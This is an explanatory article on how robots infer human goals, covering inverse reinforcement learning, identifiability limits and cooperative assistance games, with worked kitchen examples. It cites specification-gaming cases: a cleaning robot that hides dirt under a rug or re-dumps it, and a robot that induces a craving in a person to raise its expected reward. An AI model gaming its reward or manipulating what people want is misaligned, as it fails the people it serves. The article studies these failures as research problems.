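# Learning human goals for robot alignment: cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and its alternatives

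## What a robot has to learn, and the basic tools for learning it

Learning human goals is the branch of robotics and machine learning that studies how a robot can find out what a person wants from it. Nobody can write those wants down completely in advance, so the robot has to infer them from what the person does, says, chooses or corrects. Researchers often call the wider problem value alignment. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites an early statement of it by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be quite sure a machine's purpose is the one they really desire.

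Suppose a person comes into the kitchen, says "I want a quick Italian dinner" and puts water on to boil. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson et al., 2025) uses this scene to introduce a robot that helps with cooking. The person could want pasta or rice, and the ingredients allow several pasta sauces. The robot cannot start from a complete list of possible dinners, because the same ingredients combine into countless recipes.

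More careful instructions also leave things out. *Physical AI* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of telling a robot to put a sealed sample container upright in a particular cabinet and close the door. The instruction omits that the robot should let go of the container and that something should be supporting the container at that point. In the team's account, a full specification needs an acceptable outcome, constraints on how the robot reaches it (the seal stays intact), preferences among the acceptable ways of reaching it (a shorter trip is better), and a way to check that the job is done.

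People leave things out even when they are deliberately teaching. Someone showing a robot how to carry a knife across a cluttered kitchen may steer the robot well clear of the hot stove but forget, on some runs, to keep the blade away from people. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) attributes this to limited working memory. People also tend to think of a task as a series of steps, and so specify the steps, when they care only about the result. *Distill* (2026) gives the example of a hospital robot told to deliver ibuprofen to a doctor. The robot could just as well ask a nurse to take it, if the goal is only for the doctor to end up with the ibuprofen.

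### Why a hand-written reward fails

The usual way to give a robot a goal is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for what is better for the person. The robot then looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues repeat an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns the most reward by repeatedly cleaning up the dirt and dumping it back on the floor.

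Rewarding a robot for results instead of actions can still produce the wrong behavior. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that a robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) simulated a version of this failure on a floor of 25 cells, four of them dirty. The robot can carry dirt to a bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor awards a point for every cell that does not look dirty. Over 20 random layouts, a hand-coded routine that only covered dirt averaged 24.0 points and one that carried it to the bin averaged 23.9, so the sensor score gives no reason to prefer removing the dirt. A neural network that Osei trained on that score reached 23 points and took nothing to the bin.

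Osei deliberately designed the loophole and trained on a single layout, so the exercise shows how a robot can exploit a loophole, but not how often real designers leave one. After Osei added a penalty for covering dirt, or for picking it up and never delivering it, the robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two of the four loads. But Osei could write that penalty only because the trick was already known, and the training also needed 20 recorded episodes of proper cleaning.

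An omission from a reward can go unnoticed for a long time. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) describes a designer called Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that should reach a pot of gold and keep to dirt paths. She doesn't think of lava, and there is none in the places she has in mind. The robot would behave the same way there with or without a penalty for lava, so testing in those places would not reveal the omission. It comes to light when the robot drives through lava somewhere else.

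One reasonable response to these problems is to write a better reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* grants that, in principle, some function of the robot's actions and observations always matches the true objective. But such a function often involves complicated dependencies over long stretches of time, which makes it prohibitively hard to use. This is why researchers are interested in having the robot learn the reward.

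### Predicting, knowing and sharing

A kitchen robot could learn to predict what the cook will do next, to know what the cook wants, or to share a goal with the cook. These are different abilities, but discussions of "intention" often fail to distinguish them. Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2024), in *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, complain that the word can mean anything from a strategy to the choice of an object.

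Prediction means forecasting a person's behaviour. If a person is laying out car parts for a robot to weld, the robot can predict where the person will put the next part from past movements alone, without knowing what the person is trying to build. Hoffman and colleagues call the boundary between prediction and goal inference blurry, and engineering practice bears this out. Some systems infer a goal first and use it to forecast the movement, while others classify the movement first and infer the goal from it.

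The difference shows when circumstances change. *Understanding and Sharing Intentions* (Tomasello, Carpenter and colleagues, 2005) describes it in infants. At six months, infants can predict what people will do in familiar situations. Tomasello and colleagues interpret the experiments as showing that by nine months, infants understand that a person has a goal and will persist until they reach it, which lets infants predict actions in at least some new situations. A robot with a six-month-old's skills expects the cook to reach for the usual shelf. If the pasta has moved, only a robot with some representation of the goal has grounds to expect the cook to search for it.

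Watching someone succeed can also be insufficient to show what they want. Tomasello and colleagues imagine a child walking towards a closed box with a new pair of scissors. She may want the box open, or she may want to cut it open herself, and she would walk to it the same way in either case. If someone opens the box before she arrives, she will be pleased in the first case but not in the second. A robot could therefore predict her path perfectly and still be unable to determine whether opening the box would help her or spoil her fun.

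Learning a person's goal is different from sharing it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a person's behaviour in the morning conveys a desire for coffee, but people don't need a robot that wants coffee for itself. They give the robot one fixed objective, to maximise reward for the human, whatever that reward turns out to be. People who act together usually have more in common than this. Tomasello and colleagues, adapting the philosopher Michael Bratman, require that the partners respond to one another, that each has the goal of doing the thing together and both know it, and that they coordinate their plans well enough for either to help with the other's part. A child and an adult adding blocks to the same tower may meet all these conditions, or the child may be ignoring the adult or merely taking turns. Most robotics needs only a weaker definition, in which a shared goal is one that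 both agents hold and each believes the other holds. It is often accompanied by joint attention, where two agents attend to the same thing and each is aware that the other does.

Great apes may show that knowing a goal is different from sharing one. Tomasello and colleagues think apes can understand another's goal to some degree but do not form shared goals. Chimpanzees tended to wait patiently when a person tried and failed to hand them food, and left earlier when the person refused, which suggests some grasp of what the person was trying to do. Others, notably Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk, doubt that apes understand anything beyond behaviour, so the evidence from apes supports the distinction but does not settle it.

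### States, rewards and policies

Most of the formal work uses the vocabulary of the Markov decision process. At each time step, the world is in some state, such as "water boiling, pasta in the cupboard, cook at the stove". The robot takes an action, and the state changes, usually with an element of chance. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state.

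The reward function scores each step. The robot does not know the person's reward function, so it helps to write the function with adjustable numbers, called the reward parameters θ. One value of θ might weight speed heavily and tidiness lightly, while another does the reverse. A goal is the special case in which θ specifies one desired outcome, such as pasta on the table.

Rewards arrive at different times, so the theory needs a rule for adding them up. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for every step of delay. The value of a policy is the expected total:

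value = expected sum of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a dinner worth 10 points counts for 9 if it is one step away and about 7.3 if it is three steps away. Raising γ towards 1 makes the robot give more weight to later rewards.

All this assumes that the robot can see the whole state, but usually it cannot. The cupboard door is shut, and nobody can observe what the cook has in mind. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, part of the state is hidden, and the robot receives observations that carry some information about it. The mathematics came from operations research, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied it to choosing actions in artificial intelligence.

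In a POMDP, the robot keeps a belief, a probability distribution over whatever it cannot see, and updates it after each observation. The policy maps each belief to an action. Opening a cupboard to look inside, or asking "red or white sauce?", cooks no food, but it can improve later decisions enough to be worth doing. When θ is among the hidden quantities, finding out what the person wants becomes part of the robot's planning problem, and the person's actions become observations.

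### Reading a goal from one step

A robot should update its belief about a person's goal when the person moves. The cook from the earlier example is now standing midway between two cupboards, one with pasta and one with rice. The robot initially considers the two goals equally likely. The cook then takes one step towards the pasta.

To learn anything from the step, the robot needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's actions depend on what the person wants. If people always took the best action, a single step would prove the goal. They do not; people turn the wrong way, or change their minds. The standard compromise is the Boltzmann-rational human, who chooses better actions more often but sometimes makes mistakes. The probability of an action is

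P(action | goal) = exp(β × value of the action for that goal) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all available actions.

The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action. Suppose a step towards the goal is worth 1, a step away is worth 0, and β = 2. Then exp(2 × 1) is about 7.39 and exp(2 × 0) is 1, which add up to 8.39. A cook who wants pasta steps towards the pasta with probability 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or about 0.88. A cook who wants rice makes the same move by mistake with probability 1 ÷ 8.39, or about 0.12.

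The robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief from these figures. It multiplies the prior probability of each goal by the probability of the observed step under that goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The product is 0.5 × 0.88 = 0.44 for pasta and 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.06 for rice. Pasta's share of the total is 0.88, so one step has raised the robot's belief that the goal is pasta from 50 to about 88 per cent.

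The answer depends heavily on β, as the same calculation with other values shows:

| β | Belief in pasta after one step | After a second step the same way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.3% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0 the model treats the cook as moving at random, so the step is equally likely under either goal and the robot learns nothing, however long it watches. The result also depends on the starting odds. If the robot had begun with a 90 per cent probability on rice, the first step at β = 2 would have put pasta at 45 per cent. Hoffman and colleagues consider this sensitivity to priors and modelling choices one of the main weaknesses of Bayesian methods, but they value the methods because anyone can inspect the assumptions.

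The calculation makes two further assumptions. The first is that the person's goal is on the robot's list. The robot's belief has to add up to 100 per cent over the listed goals, so if the cook was going to fetch an unlisted glass beside the pasta, the robot becomes confident of something false. The second is that mistakes are random, so the Boltzmann formula leaves out systematic errors, such as a cook always underestimating how long rice takes. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) notes this limitation and says the model is widely used anyway. The calculation can also run in the opposite direction. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) uses it to choose the movements of animated characters so that viewers infer the right goals.

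### Two families of methods

If we replace the two cupboards with a range of possible values of θ, and the single step with a record of behaviour, the kitchen calculation becomes inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from what someone does. It belongs to a family of methods that can be called reward inference. In these methods, the human has a reward function that the robot does not know, and behaviour, comparisons, corrections and words are all evidence about it. The family also includes the assistance game, in which human and robot both receive the human's reward but only the human knows θ.

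Active inference comes from cognitive science, where it describes the brain as a prediction machine. An active inference agent has a generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden states produce its observations. Instead of a reward function, it has prior preferences, a distribution over the observations that it acts to bring about, and it ranks policies by a score called expected free energy. *Interactive inference* (Maisto, Donnarumma and Pezzulo, 2022) extends the scheme to two agents in a maze who must press a red or a blue button together. Each agent starts with a belief, which can be uncertain, about which buttons the pair will press, and revises it by watching where the other goes.

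The goal may be a hidden fact about the human or something both agents settle together, and the difference affects what a robot should do. The families do not divide perfectly along that line, since Maisto and colleagues also model a leader who knows the right button and a follower who has to infer it. In the kitchen scene of Ghose and colleagues, the robot has already fetched the pasta when it asks about the sauce, and the person answers "red". If the person already had that preference, the robot's job was to uncover it with as little interference as possible. If the person had not thought about sauce until the robot asked, the robot's wording and the ingredients it had already put on the counter may have helped to produce the answer.

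## Inferring a reward from observed behaviour, and the limits of doing so

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and learns how to behave. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In their simplest case, the robot is given the person's entire policy and how each action changes the world, and it assumes that the policy is optimal for the person's reward.

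That assumption rules some rewards out. If the cook always walks to the pasta, then walking to the rice cannot lead anywhere better. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives the general requirement:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every alternative action a

R lists the reward in each state. P₁ holds the probabilities of moving between states when the person acts as usual, and Pₐ holds the corresponding probabilities for an alternative action. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix, gives the value of each state. The line therefore means that no alternative leads, on average, to a more valuable state. The inequalities are linear in R, so linear programming can search for solutions quickly.

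Too many rewards make the observed policy optimal. If R is 0 in every state, for example, all policies are equally good, including the observed one. Ng and Russell therefore favour rewards that make the person's action better than the next best one by a wide margin, and rewards that are zero in most states. These are sensible ways to get a usable answer, but they are not evidence about the person. A cook who slightly prefers pasta walks to the same cupboard as one who loves it, so the robot can't tell from the walk how strong the preference is.

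### From demonstrations to a reward, step by step

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped the requirement that the robot know the whole policy. Their motivating example was driving, which both of them could do, though neither could write down a reward function for doing it well. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure, such as the lane a car is in or its distance from the next car:

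R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …

The φs are the features and the weights are the reward parameters θ. If we add up each feature over time, with discounting, the value of a policy is the sum of these totals multiplied by their weights. Two policies with the same feature totals therefore have the same value, whatever θ is. The algorithm uses this fact as follows:

1. Average the feature totals over the demonstrations.
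2. Pick any policy and work out its totals.
3. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
4. Stop if that margin is smaller than a chosen tolerance.
5. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
6. Work out the new policy's totals and return to step 3.

Suppose a robot watches a cook who scores 0.6 for tidiness and 0.6 for speed, and starts with a policy that scores 0 and 0.2. In a simpler version of step 3, the new weights are the cook's scores minus those of the closest blend of the robot's policies found so far, which gives 0.6 for tidiness and 0.4 for speed. Three other policies are possible: the cook's own, a fussy one scoring 0.9 and 0.3, and a rushed one scoring 0.3 and 0.9. With these weights, the fussy policy is worth 0.66, the cook's own 0.60 and the rushed one 0.54, so the robot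 learns the fussy policy. The closest blend of its two policies now scores about 0.64 and 0.27. The next weights are therefore about −0.04 and 0.33, and the robot learns the rushed policy. Repeating these steps brings it closer to an even mixture of fussy and rushed, whose scores match the cook's exactly.

This robot does as well as the cook under any weights, but it tosses a coin before each dinner to decide whether to be fussy or rushed, and the cook is never either. The weights have also changed from favouring tidiness to slightly penalising it. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm is guaranteed to perform close to the demonstrator's level, but not to find the true reward.

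The guarantee was useful in the researchers' driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including a "nasty" style of hitting as many cars as possible. In that style, the demonstrator spent about 12 per cent of the time in collision and the learned policy about 13 per cent. The reward weights also mostly made sense, with collisions weighted negatively for the nice driver and positively for the nasty one. However, a person chose the final policy by inspecting those the algorithm produced in 30 rounds.

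Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, objected that many mixtures of policies can match the same totals, and Abbeel and Ng had no principled way to choose between them. They proposed the mixture that matches the totals and is otherwise as even as possible, or in technical terms has maximum entropy. When actions have certain outcomes, this leads to a simple formula:

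P(path) = exp(reward of the path) ÷ the sum of the same quantity over all paths

This is the Boltzmann formula from the cupboard example, applied to whole paths instead of single steps. To learn θ, the algorithm raises a feature's weight when the demonstrator collects more of that feature than the formula predicts, and lowers it when the demonstrator collects less.

The inferred reward can depend on whether a model assigns probabilities to whole paths or to individual steps. Suppose three routes are equally good and two of them share their first turn. The path formula gives each route a probability of one third. A step-by-step model gives the separate route one half and the other two a quarter each. If a driver used all three routes equally often, the step-by-step model would therefore assign the separate route a lower reward than the others.

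Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers. Given the start and end of a trip, the method predicted a route that shared 78.8 per cent of the distance with the real one, compared with 77.7 per cent for the best step-by-step model and 72.4 per cent for choosing the fastest route. The improvement over the step-by-step model is small. It is also only an improvement in prediction, and a model can predict a driver's turns while being wrong about the driver's reasons.

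The methods so far return one set of weights or a handful of policies, whereas the method in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) returns a probability distribution over reward functions. The calculation is the same as in the two-cupboard example, with a range of values of θ in place of pasta and rice. The distribution shows the robot what the observed behaviour leaves uncertain about the reward. Finding the distribution takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to solve a planning problem for each θ to find out how likely the actions are. Researchers therefore approximate it by sampling, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces a sampler as a successor to Ramachandran and Amir's.

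### What behaviour leaves open

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows, for the standard human models, how much of the reward a robot could recover if its model were exactly right and it could watch the human for ever.

It is harder to infer the rewards of people who choose perfectly than of people who make mistakes. A cook who never errs chooses pasta over rice whether it is worth 1 point more or 100. A Boltzmann-rational cook with β = 2 who chooses pasta 88 per cent of the time must value it 1 point more than rice, since a larger difference would produce fewer mistakes.

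Some ambiguity remains even then. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the reward function gives the cook 4,500 points for arriving at the stove and deducts 5,000 for leaving it one step later. Discounted by one step, the deduction is worth 4,500, so the two cancel and the cook behaves as if neither existed. Adding rewards of this kind is called potential shaping. Rewards that depend on chance can also cancel on average. If a cupboard contains pasta half the time, rewards of 100 for finding it and −100 for not finding it average to zero.

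These changes are harmless while the robot acts in the world where it learned, because they leave the ranking of policies the same. They matter when the discount factor or the world changes. If the robot plans with γ = 0.91, the penalty for leaving the stove, discounted to the moment of arrival, is 4,550 points. Passing the stove now loses the robot 50 points, so it will avoid the stove even if dinner is worth 10. With γ = 0.89 it gains 50 points per visit, so it will keep going back and forth past the stove. If someone starts stocking the cupboard 60 per cent of the time, opening it becomes worth 20 points for no good reason. Skalse and Abate prove that, for all the standard human models, any change in the discount factor or in how actions affect the world can make the learned reward as wrong as their measure of error allows.

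This result concerns what behaviour alone can guarantee. A robot with a sensible prior would think it very unlikely that anyone values standing at a stove at 4,500 points, but it would be rejecting that reward because of its prior, not because of the cook's behaviour.

### Small errors in the human model

Models of human behaviour are never exactly right. Skalse and Abate find that the Boltzmann model tolerates some errors, while a model that assumes perfect choices tolerates none. If the robot only needs to find the person's best policy, the Boltzmann model can be wrong as long as it still makes the best action the most likely one in every state. If the robot needs to rank all policies correctly, the model can be wrong only about β. The Boltzmann result is more forgiving than the cupboard calculation suggested because it assumes that the robot already knows the person's policy exactly. After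 seeing only one or two steps, a robot with the wrong β will still be too confident or too hesitant.

Errors about the discount factor or about the effects of actions are more serious. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small distance means that optimising one reward loses little as measured by the other. They cannot guarantee an error below 0.5, the point at which the two rewards are almost unrelated, if the robot misjudges the person's discount factor even slightly. This is a problem because researchers often set the discount factor fairly arbitrarily.

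Skalse and Abate also prove that a tiny change in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. The proof relies on people who are nearly indifferent between their options. If pasta is worth 0.01 more than rice and β = 2, the cook chooses pasta 50.5 per cent of the time, and a change of one percentage point would make rice look better. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such near-indifference is unlikely, and suggest excluding it. The results about discounting cannot be avoided so simply, although they too concern the worst case. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), who found that wrong models of human behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve.

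Human discounting is a particular problem because people, unlike most robots, probably do not apply a constant discount factor γ. Behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then levels off. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefit of 30 arrives one step later. With k = 1, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the outset, so the person joins. After joining, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person prefers to go home.

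A resolute person joins a gym and exercises despite the temptation to go home. A naïve person joins but goes home without exercising. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home, so they never join. All three have the same reward function, and Skalse and Abate leave open which of them people most resemble.

Giving the robot the correct model of the person would not solve the problem either. They prove that in almost any environment where tasks end after a limited time, some other reward produces exactly the same behaviour but a different best policy under ordinary discounting. The only general exception is when the robot's discount factor γ equals the weight the person gives a reward one step away, which is 0.5 in the gym example. Even with unlimited data, a robot cannot always work out from a person's lapses what a consistent version of that person would do.

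### When nobody knows how rational the person is

A robot cannot separate a person's weaknesses from their wishes using behaviour alone, so it could not learn both that way in the gym example. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, the rule that turns the reward into a policy. The robot's human model is its guess about the planner.

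The cupboard calculation shows that the same behaviour can fit different rewards. A cook with β = 2, for whom a step towards the pasta is worth 1 and a step away 0, takes the step towards it with probability 0.88. If both signs are reversed, the step is worth −1 and β = −2, which describes a cook who favours worse actions. The probability is still 0.88, because −2 × −1 is also 2. A cook who wants pasta and chooses well therefore behaves just like one who wants to avoid it and chooses badly. A third cook, an indifferent planner with R = 0, might want nothing and walk to the pasta purely out of habit.

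Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the robot already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more data cannot help. Any reward function fits the behaviour if the planner is free to vary. Citing earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever policy the robot then follows, its loss is at least half the maximum possible under some reward it has not ruled out.

The usual solution to such problems is Occam's razor, a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The habit explanation is nearly that short, since it consists of that program plus a statement that the reward is zero. A realistic explanation needs much more detail. In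 one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account of a shopper would have to specify how large such effects are and which of them are mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex than the silly ones, and because program length depends on the programming language, they have to assume a reasonable one. The mirror image, which reverses both the planner and the reward, is a problem even without that conjecture. Even if the true explanation were the simplest of all, its mirror image would take only a few extra symbols, so preferring simpler explanations cannot distinguish a person's wishes from their exact opposite.

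Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the robot needs "normative assumptions" that it cannot get from observation: beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree when they judge one another's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that one source of such assumptions is the process by which a person reaches a decision. Suppose a poker player with a very strong hand calls her opponent's bet. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has an even better hand. She takes the same action in both cases but reaches it by different steps. To use this difference, the robot would have to know which process in her brain represents the chance of winning, and that also requires interpretation.

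The algorithms above all assume a planner, so the theorem does not show that they fail. Setting β above zero is itself a normative assumption, and it rules out the cook who hates pasta before the calculation begins. The taxi model predicted routes well on an assumption of this kind. The theorem becomes a practical problem when someone tries to drop the assumption and learn people's biases from scratch. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such attempt promising, but it starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour, so it still assumes near-rationality. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues (2019), who learned the human model and the reward in separate steps, also ran into significant practical difficulties.

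### Whether there is a reward to find

All of this assumes that the person has one reward function, however well hidden. There are reasons to doubt it.

Some values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures them. Imagine a cook who must choose between a family recipe and a dish that is better for a guest's heart, and who prefers neither. Many people in this position would still have no preference if the family recipe had slightly better cheese. No pair of numbers can describe such a cook's values, because unequal numbers would imply a preference from the start, and equal numbers would imply that any improvement creates one. A defender of a common scale can reply that the cook has a ranking but has not worked it out yet, and it is hard to see what behaviour would show who is right.

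A robot could allow for incommensurable values by keeping a set of reward functions and calling one dish better than another only when all of them agree. A Bayesian robot also considers many reward functions, but it does so because it is uncertain which one the cook has, and more observation should reduce that uncertainty. Disagreement within the set can instead mean that the cook has no ranking of the two dishes, in which case further observation will not reveal one.

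Values also shift with circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of questions changed how people described their own values. In other work, the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued with participants about which choices in a gambling puzzle were rational, and some of them changed their minds. A robot would have to decide which answer to treat as the real one, as it would with the cook who asked for red sauce only after the robot offered a choice.

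If a robot can influence what people want, then maximising an inferred reward can give it a reason to do so. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a robot that is almost sure of a person's reward. Suppose that leaving the person alone is worth 10, but the robot could instead induce a craving that is very easy to satisfy. The robot assigns a 1 per cent probability to satisfying the craving being what the person truly values in that situation, which would make inducing it worth 100. Otherwise, inducing it is worth 9.5. The expected value of inducing the craving is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5, or about 10.4, so the robot induces it.

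One proposal for detecting when a robot has overridden a person's wishes is to check whether it has led the person to act badly by the standard of the original reward. This requires a trusted original reward, which is what is in dispute. Under the proposal's definition, even failing to make someone perfectly rational counts as overriding their wishes, and its proponents admit that their formalism does not yet capture self-determination.

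### What defenders of reward inference can answer

One way to reduce the ambiguity is to collect richer evidence. In *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that observing behaviour under the same reward with two discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can remove the ambiguity up to a constant. In the stove example, payments that cancel at γ = 0.9 do not cancel at 0.8, so at 0.8 a cook who really received them would behave differently from one who did not. It is hard to make a person discount at two chosen rates, but a robot can easily watch someone in several kitchens. This resolves the ambiguity from potential shaping but not Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the proof assumes a known form of noisy rationality. It also requires the reward to stay the same from one kitchen to the next.

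Another answer is to keep the task narrow. A robot that drives on the same motorway where it learned to drive does not need the true reward, because Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers every weighting of the features. If the features miss something, performance falls only in proportion to what they miss. People can also usually rank lanes and following distances, even if they cannot rank loyalty against health. This seems the strongest answer, but it gives up much of the reason for learning a reward, which was to help in situations that nobody had demonstrated.

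Researchers can also build known biases into the human model. Evans and colleagues have done this for hyperbolic discounting, and Singh and colleagues for attitudes to risk. The finding that better models produce smaller errors supports this work. But the gym result shows that even a perfect model of a person's discounting can leave the best policy undetermined. Someone still has to decide whether to count the person's preferences when they joined or when they went home.

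Finally, people can actively help the robot learn by comparing options, correcting it or telling it what they want. They can also change how they act because they know it is learning, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an expert's ordinary performance is not always the best way to teach a robot.

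## Assistance as a game in which only the human knows the goal

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the robot only watches a person do the task well, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a poor way to teach. A person who quickly makes a cup of coffee shows the robot little beyond how to make that cup. A better teacher would explain the steps, show the robot where the spare coffee is, and say what to do if the pot is left too long on the hot plate. The robot could ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making coffee under guidance, even if the first cups were undrinkable.

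The robot also must not learn to get coffee for itself. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Dylan Hadfield-Menell describes a robot that watches someone's morning routine, then washes its own face and tries to drink coffee, when it should be making coffee while the person washes. That flaw is easy to fix, but accounting for a human who teaches the robot is harder, because the theory then has to treat the human as a decision-maker who takes the robot into account.

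Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) makes both changes. Hadfield-Menell describes it on AXRP as the simplest base case of an assistance game, in which the players share the human's reward but only the human knows θ.

### The elements of the game

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) describes a small cooking game that contains all the parts of an assistance game. The human wants either a sandwich, which takes two units of bread and one of meat, or tomato soup, which takes one of bread, one of meat and two of tomatoes. The human cannot directly tell the robot which.

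| Element | Meaning | In the cooking game |
|---|---|---|
| S | States of the world, which both players see | How much of each ingredient is ready |
| Aᴴ | The human's possible actions | Prepare a unit of bread, meat or tomatoes, or do nothing |
| Aᴿ | The robot's possible actions | The same four |
| T | Probabilities of the next state, given the state and both actions | Whatever the players prepare appears on the counter |
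| Θ | Possible values of θ | Sandwich or soup |
| R | Reward for each state and pair of actions, given θ | 1 for completing the right meal, otherwise 0 |
| P₀ | Distribution over the starting state and θ | An empty counter and, say, even odds on the two meals |
| γ | Discount factor | 0.9, say, so a quicker meal is worth more |

A game starts with a random draw from P₀. Suppose the draw gives an empty counter and soup. The human sees that θ is soup, while the robot knows only the odds. Both look at the counter and choose an action. The human prepares tomatoes and the robot prepares bread, which is safe because both meals need it. Each sees what the other did, and both receive a reward of 0 because no meal is ready. In the next step, the robot can rule out the sandwich if it assumes the human would not prepare a useless ingredient. If it then prepares meat while the human prepares more tomatoes,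 the soup is ready and both receive 1.

The robot's policy can depend on the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards. Otherwise the robot could learn what the human wants by observing the rewards. In a real kitchen, the reward represents how well things are going for the cook, which no sensor measures directly.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player. The optimal pair has the highest expected discounted reward, averaged over the possible values of θ. The human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though the definition mentions neither, because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with the principal–agent problem in economics, where an employer has to design incentives for employees who have desires of their own. The robot has no such desires, so only missing information can make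 it act against the human's interests.

### Treating the human as part of the environment

An earlier model has much the same structure but gives the human a smaller role. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defines a hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which an assistant sees the state of the world and the person's actions but not the person's goal. The definition includes states, goals, actions for each side, transition probabilities, rewards, and starting distributions for the state and the goal. It also includes the person's policy, a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action for each state and goal. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) names this model and CIRL as the two origins of assistance games.

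The person in this model need not be rational, and can respond to what the assistant does to the world, for example by walking through a door the assistant has opened. But the person's actions cannot depend on what the assistant believes, so the model cannot describe someone who prepares tomatoes first because the robot does not yet know about the soup. Malik and colleagues make the same distinction. If the human considers only the recipe and the counter, the robot faces an ordinary POMDP with the human as part of the environment, but the problem becomes a game if the human also considers what the robot believes and will do next.

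An assistant based on the simpler model can still save people a good deal of work without relying on them to teach it. Fern and colleagues tested the model with 12 computer science students on two computer tasks. In one, a player crossed a grid to fetch wood, food or gold, and the assistant tried to open the right doors along the way. It saved the students a little over half of the actions that the best possible player would have needed alone. An assistant that opened doors at random would have saved about 25 per cent, and one that knew the goal 78 per cent. In the other task, which had eight recipes, two versions of the assistant saved about 54 and 64 per cent. Both tasks were simple, with short lists of goals, and the savings were measured against a calculated optimum rather than against students working unaided.

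### Why the robot only needs to remember its belief

Games in which the players have different information are usually very hard to solve. Each player may need to track what the other has seen, what the other thinks they have seen, and so on. CIRL avoids this because both players see the same states and actions, and the only private information is the human's knowledge of θ.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a POMDP with a single decision-maker. They imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see, and so does not know θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "prepare bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". The human, who knows θ, takes the action that the rule assigns to it. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies this way, so the best it can do is also the best the two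 players can do.

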